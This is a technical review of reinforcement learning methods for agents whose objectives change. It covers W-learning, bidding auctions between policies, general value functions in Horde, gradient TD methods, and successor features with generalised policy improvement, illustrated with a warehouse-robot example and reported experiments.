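An arbitrator can also hand control to one learner at a time. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed choosing the learner that would lose most if its action were not taken. Each learner suggests an action with a number W attached, and the robot carries out the suggestion with the highest W. Each learner whose suggestion was not chosen then takes the return it predicted for its own action, subtracts the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state, and moves its W towards the result. The winner leaves its W unchanged, because otherwise W would shrink towards zero and control would keep switching between learners.

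For example, when no predator is in sight, a learner for avoiding predators loses nothing if its action isn't chosen, so its W is low. Its W is also low where another learner suggests an action that suits it. The learners need no information about one another, because the effects of the competition show up in each learner's own rewards.

At junction 2, with the original weights, the parcels learner loses 3 points if the robot drives carefully, and the energy learner loses 4 if it drives fast. The energy learner's loss is larger, so it gets its choice, and the robot correctly drives in careful mode. Now suppose floor damage is given a weight of 0.75, so that a floor learner also loses 3 points if the robot drives carefully. Fast driving is now better, with a total value of 4 against 2. But W-learning still chooses careful driving, because it compares the energy learner's loss with each of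 the other losses separately. An arbitrator that added up the learners' values would have chosen fast driving.

Humphrys had changing collections of learners in mind. When a learner joins or leaves, the others keep their action values and relearn only W, which is a much smaller job. Designers set priorities through the size of the rewards. For example, a learner with a penalty of 10 for meeting a predator wins control in more states than one with a penalty of 0.1. Chance can also affect the result, because some competitions have several possible stable winners and the outcome depends on which learner leads first.

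*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) tests a neural-network version, *deep W-learning*, on a web server that can swap parts of its own software while running. The system chose among 42 configurations, aiming for fast responses and low cost, with randomly generated costs. Over eight runs, deep W-learning had a lower average response time than a deep Q-network trained on the summed reward (0.236 against 0.248) but a higher average cost (0.168 against 0.139). Both differences were smaller than the variation in deep W-learning's results, so the experiment does not show a clear advantage for either method.

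### Bidding for control

Shabadi and Mallik's cat-feeding robot also gives control to one policy at a time, but its policies learn how much to bid as part of their ordinary training. Each policy outputs a movement and a bid between 0 and 6. The highest bidder steers the robot for the next five steps, with ties broken at random. Bids are discouraged by a penalty, equal to the bid times a constant ρ, which is subtracted from the policy's own reward. The *winner-pays* rule applies this penalty only to the policy that wins control, while the *all-pay* rule applies it to every policy.

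How much a policy should bid depends on its *control gain*, which is its expected return if it wins the next round minus its expected return if it loses. Suppose a cat is five steps away and will disappear in six. If the cat's policy wins, the robot feeds the cat and the policy gets 50 points. If it loses to a policy that steers elsewhere, the cat disappears and the policy is penalized 50 points, so the control gain is about 100. The gain is much smaller for a cat that will stay for another 150 steps. It is also much smaller for a cat next to another hungry cat, because the robot will move toward them whichever of the two policies wins.

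Shabadi and Mallik analyse a single round of bidding as a game. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no policy can do better by changing only its own bid. Under winner-pays, they prove that the policy with the largest control gain wins in every equilibrium without random bids, if its gain exceeds the next largest by more than ρ. Under all-pay, with at least three policies and clear first and second places, the only equilibrium involves random bids. The policy with the largest gain G₁ then wins with probability

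1 − G₂/(2G₁)

where G₂ is the second-largest gain. With gains of 10 and 5 the more urgent policy wins 75% of the time, and with almost equal gains it wins about half the time.

Both results assume that policies can bid high enough to reflect a large gain. In the published settings for the cat shelter, ρ is 0.1, so the maximum bid of 6 carries a penalty of only 0.6 points, compared with the 50 points for feeding a cat. The theorems therefore do not cover the most urgent moments in the experiment, when the maximum bid may be worthwhile for several policies. Winning the most urgent round also does not guarantee the best total over a whole run. The main evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

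A policy also needs information about the other cats to judge how strongly to compete, and their number keeps changing, whereas a neural network usually takes an input of fixed size. Shabadi and Mallik solve this with *attention pooling*. A small network turns the data on each cat, such as its position and remaining time, into a list of numbers hⱼ. The system then forms a weighted average of these lists:

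h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₘhₘ

The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for cats whose data match a pattern the network has learned. The weighted average has the same length for three cats as for fourteen. Each policy receives this average and the data on its own cat. All the policies are copies of one network, so the network learns from every copy's experience at once.

### Results in the cat shelter and two Atari games

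The cat shelter is a grid of 30 by 30 squares with up to eight wandering cats at a time during training. The score is the number of requests the robot meets minus the number that expire. In the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, each enemy ship counts as an objective. Shabadi and Mallik compared the auctions with deep W-learning and a single PPO policy trained on all the objectives together. The table gives averages over ten random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

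| Method | Cat shelter | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 72.5 (4.2) | 577 (43) | 3,870 (77) |
| Winner-pays auction | 49.4 (4.2) | 556 (29) | 3,903 (90) |
| Best single policy | −14.2 (41.9) | 359 (26) | 3,549 (1,170) |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 (2.4) | 311 (160) | 2,438 (626) |

Part of the auctions' very large lead in the cat shelter probably comes from easier reward design. Each auction policy got a small bonus for approaching its own cat, but a single policy has no cat of its own, so the researchers had to choose which one it should approach. A bonus for approaching the nearest cat gave the score of −14.2 in the table, with huge variation between seeds. A bonus for approaching the cat with the least time left gave −47.6, and no bonus gave −51.6. The single policy also lacked attention pooling, but this cannot explain the gap, because without pooling the winner-pays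 auction still scored 51.7 and the all-pay auction 37.7. Pooling mainly made learning start earlier, and it made the all-pay results far more consistent.

The Atari results provide less evidence about bidding. In Assault, the policies usually bid zero, so the policy in control was usually chosen at random. Shabadi and Mallik explain that the ships there do not expire, so it hardly matters which one the agent attacks first. The improvement over the single policy must then come mostly from giving each ship its own learner, which makes it easier to tell which action earned which reward. In Air-Raid, the auctions beat the single policy on average, but by much less than the single policy's own results varied between seeds.

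Deep W-learning did badly because its W values have to capture tiny differences. Over a long run with many similar targets, briefly ignoring a policy changes its expected return very little.

In the test most relevant to changing tasks, Shabadi and Mallik put up to 14 cats in the shelter after training and gave each one a copy of the policy that had trained with eight. The robot continued to perform well with no further learning, but its performance did depend on the auction settings. Without a bid penalty, every policy overbid and the score fell, while a very large penalty discouraged the policies from bidding at all. Very short turns made the robot switch between cats too often, and very long ones kept it from serving them all.

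### When the most urgent objective should lose

Because the auction compares bids one at a time, it has the same weakness as W-learning. If one cat is about to disappear from a corner while several less urgent cats sit together in the opposite corner, the lone cat's policy can win control even though the robot would score more by going to the group. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge this and suggest letting policies represent a group's urgency, perhaps through a form of majority voting.

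The experiments did not test reweighting either, since every cat was worth the same. If one cat began to count double, its policy would have more to gain from winning than any policy did in training, and it would presumably need further training to bid accordingly.

Objectives of different kinds are even harder to handle. Even a fully trained policy for protecting the shelter's floor would have to compete with cat policies that were trained without it. How often it won would depend on how many points the designers deducted for a scratch, compared with the 50 they gave for feeding a cat. For future work, Shabadi and Mallik propose ranking some kinds of objective above others, so that safety, for example, would usually come first.

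## How can an agent prepare for objectives nobody has set yet?

The cat-feeding robot can take on another cat because it has already learned to feed cats. If a warehouse robot's designers start to worry about scratched floors, the robot has no similar learning to use, because it has never estimated the damage its actions cause. A robot can prepare by predicting many things that could matter later, such as sensor readings, delays and collisions, while it still works for its current reward.

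### Predicting any signal

An ordinary value function predicts the future total of the reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended the idea to *general value functions* (GVFs), which predict the future total of any signal. The *cumulant* C is the signal to add up. The *policy* π is the behaviour that the prediction assumes, which can differ from what the agent is doing now. The *continuation function* γ is a discount that can vary from move to move, and it sets how far ahead the prediction looks. The total is

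G = C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + …

where C₁ and γ₁ belong to the next move, C₂ and γ₂ to the one after it, and so on. The GVF q(s, a) is the expected value of G when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on.

If the cumulant is the task reward and π is the agent's own policy, the GVF is an ordinary value function. If the cumulant is a light sensor's reading, the GVF predicts how much light the robot will sense over the next few seconds. If the cumulant is 1 on every move, and the continuation is 1 until the robot reaches an obstacle and 0 when it does, the GVF gives the expected number of moves to reach the obstacle.

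A general value function can also predict the probability of an event. The cumulant is 1 on the move when the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the continuation drops to 0 at that point so that the event counts only once. In an example from White, a taxi predicts its chance of hitting a wall, and the continuation drops to 0 whenever the taxi tries to move but stays in place.

An agent can learn GVFs by *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, the family of methods that includes SARSA and Q-learning. Writing v(s) for the prediction in state s and s′ for the next state, the update after each move is

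δ = C + γv(s′) − v(s)

v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

where α is a small step size. Suppose a robot predicts 10 moves until the next obstacle, and one move later predicts 7. The newer estimate implies that the first should have been 1 + 7 = 8, so δ is −2. With α = 0.1, the first estimate falls from 10 to 9.8. The robot can make this correction immediately, without waiting to reach the obstacle.

### Thousands of predictions on one robot

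In Sutton and colleagues' architecture, Horde, each GVF has its own small learner, called a *demon*. All the demons learn at once from the same stream of experience. Some predict the results of a fixed policy, and others learn a policy that maximises their own cumulant. One demon's prediction can serve as another's signal. For example, a robot can first learn how likely it is to bump into something soon, and then learn whether following a wall leads to places where a bump is likely.

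Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and the state of its motors. One demon learned to predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. Its predictions adapted when the researchers lifted the robot off a carpet, and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

In another test, the robot spun at random while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. After 100,000 moves, all eight had near-optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot as it learned needed about 25,000 moves, so training the eight one at a time would have taken about twice as long. More demons could have learned from the same random spinning without any extra moves.

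Two later experiments increased the number of predictions. The robot updated them every 100 milliseconds, so each round of calculations had to finish within that time.

| Predictions | Policies | Calculation time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,160 | 1 | 55 ms | Close to the best possible with the same inputs |
| 795 | 5 | 45 ms | Better on average than a constant guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 85 ms, on a larger computer | Estimated error fell, but no direct test |

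The first row comes from Modayil, White and Sutton's *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011). Their robot followed the walls of a small pen and predicted its 53 sensor readings, along with 487 features computed from them, over periods from 0.1 to 8 seconds. Most of the learning happened in the first 30 minutes. For a light sensor they examined closely, the prediction error after more than three hours was almost as low as that of a solution computed afterwards from the whole record.

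The other rows come from *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2018). A robot moved at random and predicted what its sensors would read if it only drove forward, reversed, turned left, turned right or stood still. To check the predictions, it interrupted its random driving every few seconds and followed one of these policies. It could not test 1,000 policies this way, so it used an error estimate that it could calculate as it learned. In a smaller test, this estimate had behaved much like the directly measured error, but it shows whether learning is progressing rather than how accurate a prediction is.

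A robot that keeps adding predictions also needs a suitable step size for each. Modayil and colleagues used the same step size for all 2,160 predictions without trouble. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2019) argues that no single step size will suit every prediction, especially when conditions change. On a prosthetic arm with 108 sensor readings, their method adjusted its own step sizes and predicted about as well as ordinary TD learning with a carefully tuned step size. This would help with objectives that designers add after deployment, when nobody is there to tune the learner.

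### Why predictions can grow without limit

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so learning about many policies at once has to be off-policy. The learning also has to use fragments of experience, because the robot's behaviour rarely matches another policy for more than a few moves in a row. Off-policy methods commonly multiply each update by the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s), where π is the policy being learned about and b is the policy the robot is following. If the robot drives fast half the time and π always does, the ratio is 2 after a fast move and 0 after a careful one.

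Large robots and realistic environments have too many states for a table, so the learner has to estimate values from features that several states share. Estimating values this way can make off-policy TD learning unstable. In an example with the same form as one in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a robot predicts scratches in two stretches of corridor, A and B. Neither ever leads to a scratch, so both true values are 0. The learner's estimates are w in A and 2w in B, where w is a single adjustable number.

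Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount is 0.9. When the robot moves from A to B, the update compares the estimate of 1 in A with a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and raises w. This raises the estimate in B twice as much as the estimate in A, so the gap is larger at the next update. If the robot followed the policy the prediction is about, it would then stay in B, where the target of 1.8w is below the estimate of 2w, so updates would lower w. But if it follows another policy that leaves B at once, these corrections are rare, and the predicted damage grows without limit, even though there is no damage and the correct value of w is 0.

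*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this kind of divergence requires three things together: shared features, off-policy data, and *bootstrapping* (learning from later estimates rather than completed totals). Q-learning is safe with a table, for example, and TD learning with linear features is safe when the data come from the policy it is evaluating.

*Gradient TD* methods allow all three. An ordinary TD update treats its target as fixed, although changing w also moves the target. Gradient TD methods correct for this with a second learned quantity, h(s), which estimates the average δ in each state. In one version, TDC, the change in w is

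α[δx(s) − γh(s)x(s′)]

where x(s) is the feature value, here 1 in A and 2 in B. On the move from A to B, δ is 0.8. Once h has learned this, the bracket equals 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.64, so w now shrinks towards the correct value.

*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) lists the drawbacks of other remedies. Least-squares methods are stable, but their computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, and reweighting the data can make updates very noisy. Gradient TD needs only a small multiple of the computation of ordinary TD, which is why it suited Horde. It still needs reasonable step sizes, and White and colleagues saw predictions diverge in early runs with more aggressive settings. It also can't provide information about actions that the robot never tries.

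The theory is less complete for neural networks. According to *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gradient TD methods also converge with neural networks, but nobody has proved that they reach the best solution. These methods have also been rare in deep reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025), Elelimy, Daley and colleagues built a version of PPO around them that clearly beat the original on two simulated robot tasks and roughly matched it on two others. Each agent they tested had a single reward, and none had to learn thousands of predictions.

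### Adding floor damage

Suppose the warehouse designers now give floor damage a weight of 1, so the weights become (1, 1, 1), but the robot has never measured damage. It needs a new GVF with damage as the cumulant, its old plan (long, then careful) as the policy, and a continuation of 1 until the end of the run. Its predictions for parcels and energy stay valid because they describe the same policy, so only the damage column is missing.

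| Action | Parcels and energy (stored) | Floor damage (to learn) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1: short | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Junction 1: long | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Junction 2: careful | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Junction 2: fast | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The robot can fill in the column by driving with a new scratch sensor. If it has kept suitable camera footage, it can also *relabel* its old experience by working out how much damage each recorded move did and learning from those records. Either way, the data have to include all four actions.

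With the column complete, the robot takes the short route, worth 3, and misses the best plan, which is to drive the long route fast and is worth 4. Its value for the long route is still based on careful driving, as it was when the designers withdrew energy. If the robot had also stored predictions for driving the long route fast, it would already have the values of 9 for parcels and −5 for energy, and would need to learn only that this plan causes no damage. Storing more policies makes it more likely that a good plan is ready when the task changes, but the robot then needs a separate prediction of the new component for each policy.

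How the robot learns also affects which plan it finds. Suppose it learns by driving, starts every damage estimate at 0, and reconsiders its choices after each run. The estimate for careful driving falls first, because the scratches happen there, and the one-step update lowers the long route's estimate at junction 1 only on later runs. Once the estimate for careful falls below −1, fast looks better at junction 2. The robot then tries fast before it has given up on the long route, and so finds the best plan. A robot that finished evaluating its old plan before changing anything would take the short route instead.

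### Choosing what to predict

Nobody had to predict floor damage in advance, and there are far more possible cumulants than a robot can track. Designers can choose some by hand or include every sensor, as Modayil and colleagues did. Including every sensor covers a future objective only if some sensor responds to it.

An agent can also choose its own cumulants. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (Modayil and Abbas, 2023) describes an agent that first learns which of its inputs best predict the next reward. It then makes each of these inputs the cumulant of a new GVF, and uses what it learns from predicting them to choose better actions. The agent in *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) instead uses *meta-gradients* to gradually change its cumulants so that learning to predict them helps with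 its main task.

Both methods look for signals that are useful for the current reward, which is a drawback when the reward will change. If a warehouse robot gains nothing by avoiding scratches, the methods are unlikely to pick scratches as a signal. Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) say in *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning* that reward should not be the only test of whether a prediction is worth learning. Another test could be whether it improves the agent's existing predictions.

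In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, Nath, Subbaraj and colleagues (2023) partly separate discovery from the reward. Their agent first learns to divide each image into a few parts, usually corresponding to objects, by trying to reconstruct the image from them. It then creates one cumulant for each part, and only this second step depends on the reward. The method can miss small objects and tends to merge objects of similar colours, so it might not notice a faint scratch on a grey floor.

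The proposal by Hayes and colleagues to look for unusual states goes further because it needs no reward. A robot could group its camera images by similarity and create a cumulant for entering each small, distinctive group. Scratched floors might form one such group, but so might patches of sunlight, and the robot could not tell which its designers will care about.

### Sharing what the predictions have in common

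Horde learns each GVF separately. This makes it easy to add or delete one, but a robot that has learned to reach 25 places in a building must learn to reach the 26th from scratch. A *universal value function approximator* is a single network that takes a description of the goal as an extra input, so it estimates Q(s, a, g) for any goal g. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) explains that the network's internal layers can learn structure shared by the tasks and apply it to a new goal.

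*Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) describes a way to build such a network from a Horde. The agent first learns separate values for a set of goals and arranges them in a grid, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then finds a short list of numbers for each state and each goal, so that multiplying a state's list by a goal's list entry by entry and adding the products approximates the corresponding value in the grid. Finally, it trains networks to produce these lists from descriptions of states and goals. Given a description of a new goal, the agent can then produce its list and compute the goal's value in every state without further learning.

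Arora extended the method to agents that choose among multi-step skills, and tested it on a grid of four rooms. After training on goals in three of the rooms, the agent reached goals in the fourth in close to the fewest possible steps, and did better than a universal approximator without the extension. Its training runs had started in all four rooms, however, so only the goals were new. A network trained on locations also has no input for a goal such as "avoid scratches". World value functions, which learn values for reaching every possible goal, build on a similar idea.

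### Behaviour that helps the predictions

A robot that always follows its best plan learns little about anything else. In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning*, McLeod, Lo and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect data for its predictions when it had no other task. Its reward after each move was the total change in the parameters of all its GVFs. Once a prediction is accurate, its parameters hardly change, so the agent is rewarded for going where it can still learn.

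Random noise can inflate this reward, because it keeps changing the parameters without teaching the agent anything. In a small maze with four goals, two had constant cumulants, one had a very noisy cumulant, and one had a cumulant that drifted slowly. The agent should eventually have visited only the drifting goal. It kept returning to the noisy goal with a standard off-policy learner, but behaved correctly when its GVFs used *successor features*, which are GVFs that predict the future total of each reward feature under one policy.

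McLeod and colleagues also found that replaying old experience made the standard learner worse, because the stored cumulants were out of date. A robot that relabels its records should therefore recalculate the cumulants whenever their definition changes. Replay did help with successor features, which do not depend on the current cumulant.

### Does preparation speed up a later change?

The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues is one of the clearest examples of using stored GVFs for objectives that appear and disappear, though its designers built much of it by hand. Stored predictions can also trigger a fixed response. Günther and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot learned to predict collisions and acted to avoid them. Triggering a fixed response requires no further learning, but someone has to choose the response beforehand.

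McLeod and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about changing signals. In their maze, agents with successor features tracked the changing cumulants much better than agents without them. Their theory supports this. If an agent already has accurate successor features when a cumulant changes, it only has to relearn how the features determine the immediate signal. After T observations, the guaranteed squared error shrinks roughly as log(T)/T, compared with 1/√T at best for a method that learns the values directly. However, the new cumulant has to be a weighted sum of features the agent already has, so the warehouse robot would need a feature that reflects scratches.

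Nath and colleagues tested adaptation in games. When the objects that an agent had to collect moved after every episode, their agent learned faster than a standard deep Q-network without GVFs. It also got higher average rewards in two video games that presented a new level each time. In those video games, agents with random cumulants, or with cumulants chosen only for their effect on the reward, did no better than the standard network, so extra predictions alone were not enough. None of these tests changed the objective, since the agent was still collecting the same objects or playing the same game. Nath and colleagues left adaptation without further learning to future work.

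Sutton and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that they had mostly shown how to learn such knowledge and had only suggested how to use it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* still lists ten goals that no published evaluation has shown together in one agent. They include learning before a reward makes the knowledge useful, and transferring that knowledge later in the same uninterrupted run. A more direct test for the warehouse would compare a robot that has predicted scratches for months at a weight of zero with one that starts measuring them on the day they begin to count toward the reward. The difference in their losses while they adapt would show how much the preparation helped, and repeating the test with objectives the designers had not thought of would show how often it helps.

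## How can old policies serve a new reward at once?

If the warehouse robot had already stored predictions for driving the long route fast, it would have been almost ready for a reward that counted floor damage. An agent can prepare for such changes by keeping a library of policies and predicting every reward component under each one. When the weights change, the agent uses these predictions to choose, in each state, the action with the highest predicted total reward under any stored policy. This requires no further learning, and the agent often does better than it would by following any single stored policy.

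### Successor features

The predictions in such a library are successor features, which McLeod and colleagues' agent used to track changing cumulants. If φ₁ is the list of reward features that the agent observes on its next move, φ₂ the list on the move after that, and so on, the successor features of a policy are

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

If the reward is always a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then

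Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

This is the identity from value decomposition written as a dot product, which multiplies each feature's total by its weight and adds the results. For example, the list (6, −1, −4) for going long and then driving carefully gives 6 with weights (1, 0, 0). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this zero-shot policy evaluation, since only the weights w have to change.

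In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barreto, Dabney and colleagues reached the identity differently, by generalising Peter Dayan's 1993 *successor representation*, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state. Their main addition was a way to use the successor features of several policies together.

In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) describe successor features as a compromise between storing one number per action and learning a full model of the environment. An agent with a full model can evaluate any plan, but the model is hard to learn and searching it is slow. In their example, a commuter who stops for coffee on the way to work needs three numbers for each route (its length, the quality of the coffee and the quality of the food) but no map.

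### Two stored policies for the robot

Suppose the robot has stored two policies. The first, its original plan, takes the long route and then drives carefully. The second takes the short route but would drive fast if the robot were ever at junction 2. The robot has learned the successor features of both, off-policy where necessary. The designers then stop counting energy, so the weights become (1, 0, 0).

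| Action | Value under the first policy | Value under the second policy | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1: short | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction 1: long | 6 | 9 | **9** |
| Junction 2: careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Junction 2: fast | 9 | 9 | **9** |

In *generalised policy improvement* (GPI), the agent takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The robot therefore goes long and then drives fast, which earns 9, compared with 6 for the first policy alone and 7 for the second.

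The second policy alone would have been enough for this change, because its values are already higher for the long route. If the weight on energy had risen to 3 instead, the best plan would be long and careful, worth 3. Under the second policy alone, the long route is worth −6 and the short route −5, so the robot would take the short one. With both policies in its library, the robot finds the best plan after either change. These two policies are enough for any weights, because together they cover everything that can follow a long move.

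Larger problems are rarely this simple. Suppose the commuter wants to visit café A and then café B, but knows only a route through A, a route through B, and a detour through the park that passes A and then B. GPI finds the best route by following the first route to A and then the rest of the detour from there. If the commuter didn't know the detour, GPI would never lead them from A to B.

### The GPI theorem

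Barreto and colleagues proved that GPI with exact values does at least as well as every stored policy, from every state. The proof starts with Qmax(s, a), the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes action a, makes its next choice by GPI, and then receives the Qmax value of that choice. GPI's choice has at least as high a value as the action any stored policy would take there, so this plan has a value of at least Qmax(s, a). The same argument shows that the value never falls as the agent makes more of its choices by GPI, so in the limit, using GPI forever also has a value of at least Qmax(s, a).

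Stored values are usually estimates. If each may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee becomes

Q under GPI ≥ Qmax − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1 in the value estimates, GPI could do worse than the best stored policy by as much as 2. The same limit applies to ordinary policy improvement, but GPI takes the highest value in the library, so it tends to select overestimates. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues therefore kept updating the successor features of whichever policy had the highest value.

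The theorem covers a library the agent has already learned. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing when a single task's reward changes while the agent is still learning that task.

### How far from the best possible?

A weak library gives a weak guarantee, so Barreto and colleagues also compared GPI with the best policy for the new task. Suppose the library contains an optimal policy for each of several old sets of weights, and d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. Then the loss is at most

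2(φmax × d + ε)/(1 − γ)

where φmax is the largest length of any feature list, measured like the length of an arrow. The new and old rewards differ by at most φmax × d on each move, which adds up to φmax × d/(1 − γ) over a whole run. The factor of 2 appears because the change can lower the value of the old policy and raise the best possible value.

The bound is loose. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the feature lists have length at most 1, the weight lists have length 1, and all values are exact. No policy can earn more than 10. If the nearest old weights are 0.2 away (an angle of about 11 degrees), the bound allows a loss of 4. At a distance of 1, it allows a loss of 20, which is the whole range from the worst possible return to the best.

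For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1, every possible set of new weights must be within 0.05 of some old set. This takes 63 policies with two features and at least 1,600 with three. The bound doesn't reflect any benefit from combining policies, because its proof uses only the one with the nearest weights. With exact values, an agent that followed only that policy would satisfy the same bound.

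### Experiments in rooms

Barreto and colleagues first tested GPI in a two-dimensional world of four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up 12 objects on the way. The objects belonged to three classes, each worth between −1 and 1 point. The agent faced 250 tasks in sequence, each lasting 20,000 moves, and the class values changed with each task. It began each task with GPI over its old policies, learned a new policy for the task, and added it to the library. Its average return was more than double that of *probabilistic policy reuse*, an earlier method that also draws on old policies. That method did about twice as well as Q-learning that restarted on every task. These results reflect both immediate reuse and further learning during each task, and the agents received a signal whenever the task changed.

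A second test came closer to acting without further learning. A simulated arm with two joints trained to reach four of 12 targets, and as it trained, it also got better at reaching the other eight. But its features were its distances from all 12 targets, so the researchers had already given it the measurements it would need to reach those eight.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, used a three-dimensional room that the agent saw only through first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels. The room held televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each task set the reward for each type of object. The agent trained on a few tasks with only positive rewards, then faced new ones that required avoiding some objects. With GPI it performed very well almost at once, while learning such a task normally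 takes hundreds of millions of moves. On some tasks, agents that learned in the ordinary way eventually matched or overtook it. A version that started with GPI and kept learning a specialised policy beat the other methods on almost all tasks.

The 2020 experiment shows the same pattern in a simpler setting, a 10-by-10 grid with ten items of coffee or food. The agent had learned one policy for collecting coffee and another for collecting food. When it had to collect coffee and avoid food, GPI immediately produced reasonable behaviour, although the agent had never practised avoiding anything. Q-learning performed much worse than GPI at first but eventually did better.

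### Finding the weights and the features

The warehouse robot's designers tell it the new weights. The agents in the four rooms and the three-dimensional room had to infer them from rewards, by finding the w for which φ · w best predicts each reward r. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the least-squares solution, which needs only a small set of examples with known rewards:

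w = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of φr)

Here φφᵀ is the table of products of every pair of features. Suppose the robot makes a short trip with 7 parcels and −4 energy and receives 5 points, then makes a long, fast trip with 9 parcels and −5 energy and receives 6.5. The only weights that fit both trips are 1 for parcels and 0.5 for energy. Neither trip scratched the floor, so the weight on floor damage is still unknown. The formula has no unique answer until the robot scratches the floor at least once.

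Inferring weights is much easier than learning a policy. In the three-dimensional room, the agent inferred them so quickly that its improvement was barely visible on graphs of the other agents' learning. Barreto and colleagues suggested that an agent could also use the size of the prediction error to detect a new task.

The features are harder to obtain. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the need to define them in advance as one of the two main limitations of successor features, since they may omit something important. In the four rooms, Barreto and colleagues also tried learning the features. They trained a neural network to predict the rewards of the first 20 tasks from one shared layer, and used that layer as the features. The agent reached good performance sooner with these than with the exact features, possibly because the exact features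 were zero unless the agent touched an object or the goal, while the learned ones were active almost everywhere and gave it more to learn from.

In the 2018 work, learning features and successor features at the same time was unstable because each depended on the other. Barreto and colleagues solved this by using the rewards of the training tasks as the features. The successor features are then ordinary action values, one for each combination of policy and training task, and the agent can learn them from real rewards. For example, if the robot has trained with weights (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the average of those two rewards is the reward for (1, 0.5, 0). But both training tasks give floor damage a weight of zero, so no combination of their rewards can include it.

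Barreto and colleagues extended the bound to rewards that the features cannot express by adding the largest gap between such a reward and an expressible one. They tested this with training tasks that always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward. When new tasks gave the two types different rewards, performance sometimes fell, but usually not by much. Other methods learn features before the agent has seen any rewards.

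*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the reward to be any function of the features, not just a weighted sum. For each possible combination of feature values, its agent predicts how often the combination will occur, with later occurrences discounted. It then multiplies each prediction by the new reward for that combination. However, the number of predictions grows quickly with the number of features.

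### Lehnert, Tellex and Littman's counterexample

Successor features separate the reward from the environment, but they still depend on the policy. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) illustrate this in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* with two small tasks that differ only in their rewards. The optimal policy takes action a in every state of one task, but takes action b in the second state of the other. This difference also changes the successor features of the first state, so the successor features learned for one optimal policy are wrong for the other.

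The warehouse robot has the same problem with the long route. The route's list is (6, −1, −4) if the robot drives carefully afterwards and (9, −5, 0) if it drives fast, and no choice of weights turns one list into the other.

Lehnert and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 10 by 10 grid. Their agent kept updating a single set of successor features as the goal moved. When the goal moved by one square, the agent adapted much more easily than one that learned only total values. When the goal moved between the four corners, it needed an average of 34.5 steps per episode, while the other agent needed 99.5. But this required a burst of almost random exploration each time the goal moved. When the agent explored at a constant rate of 30%, it learned the first corner and then ran out of time on the next. It easily solved the task when a goal like the first one returned, so it had kept its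 old solution but couldn't adapt it.

The agent in this experiment had no library of stored policies. GPI avoids the problem by storing separate successor features for each policy and using them only to evaluate that policy, for which they stay correct, so it does not have to assume that the old policies are still optimal. But the counterexample still explains why GPI can miss the best plan. If no stored policy behaves well after some action, GPI will undervalue that action, however accurate its predictions are. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the other main limitation of successor features, which do not directly provide an optimal policy for an arbitrary new reward.

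### Which policies are worth storing?

A library's features may express every task even when its policies are useless. Barreto and colleagues imagine training the agent in the three-dimensional room only on tasks that penalise picking things up, so that standing still would be optimal in all of them. The agent could then represent a task that rewards picking up balloons, but every policy in its library would keep it still.

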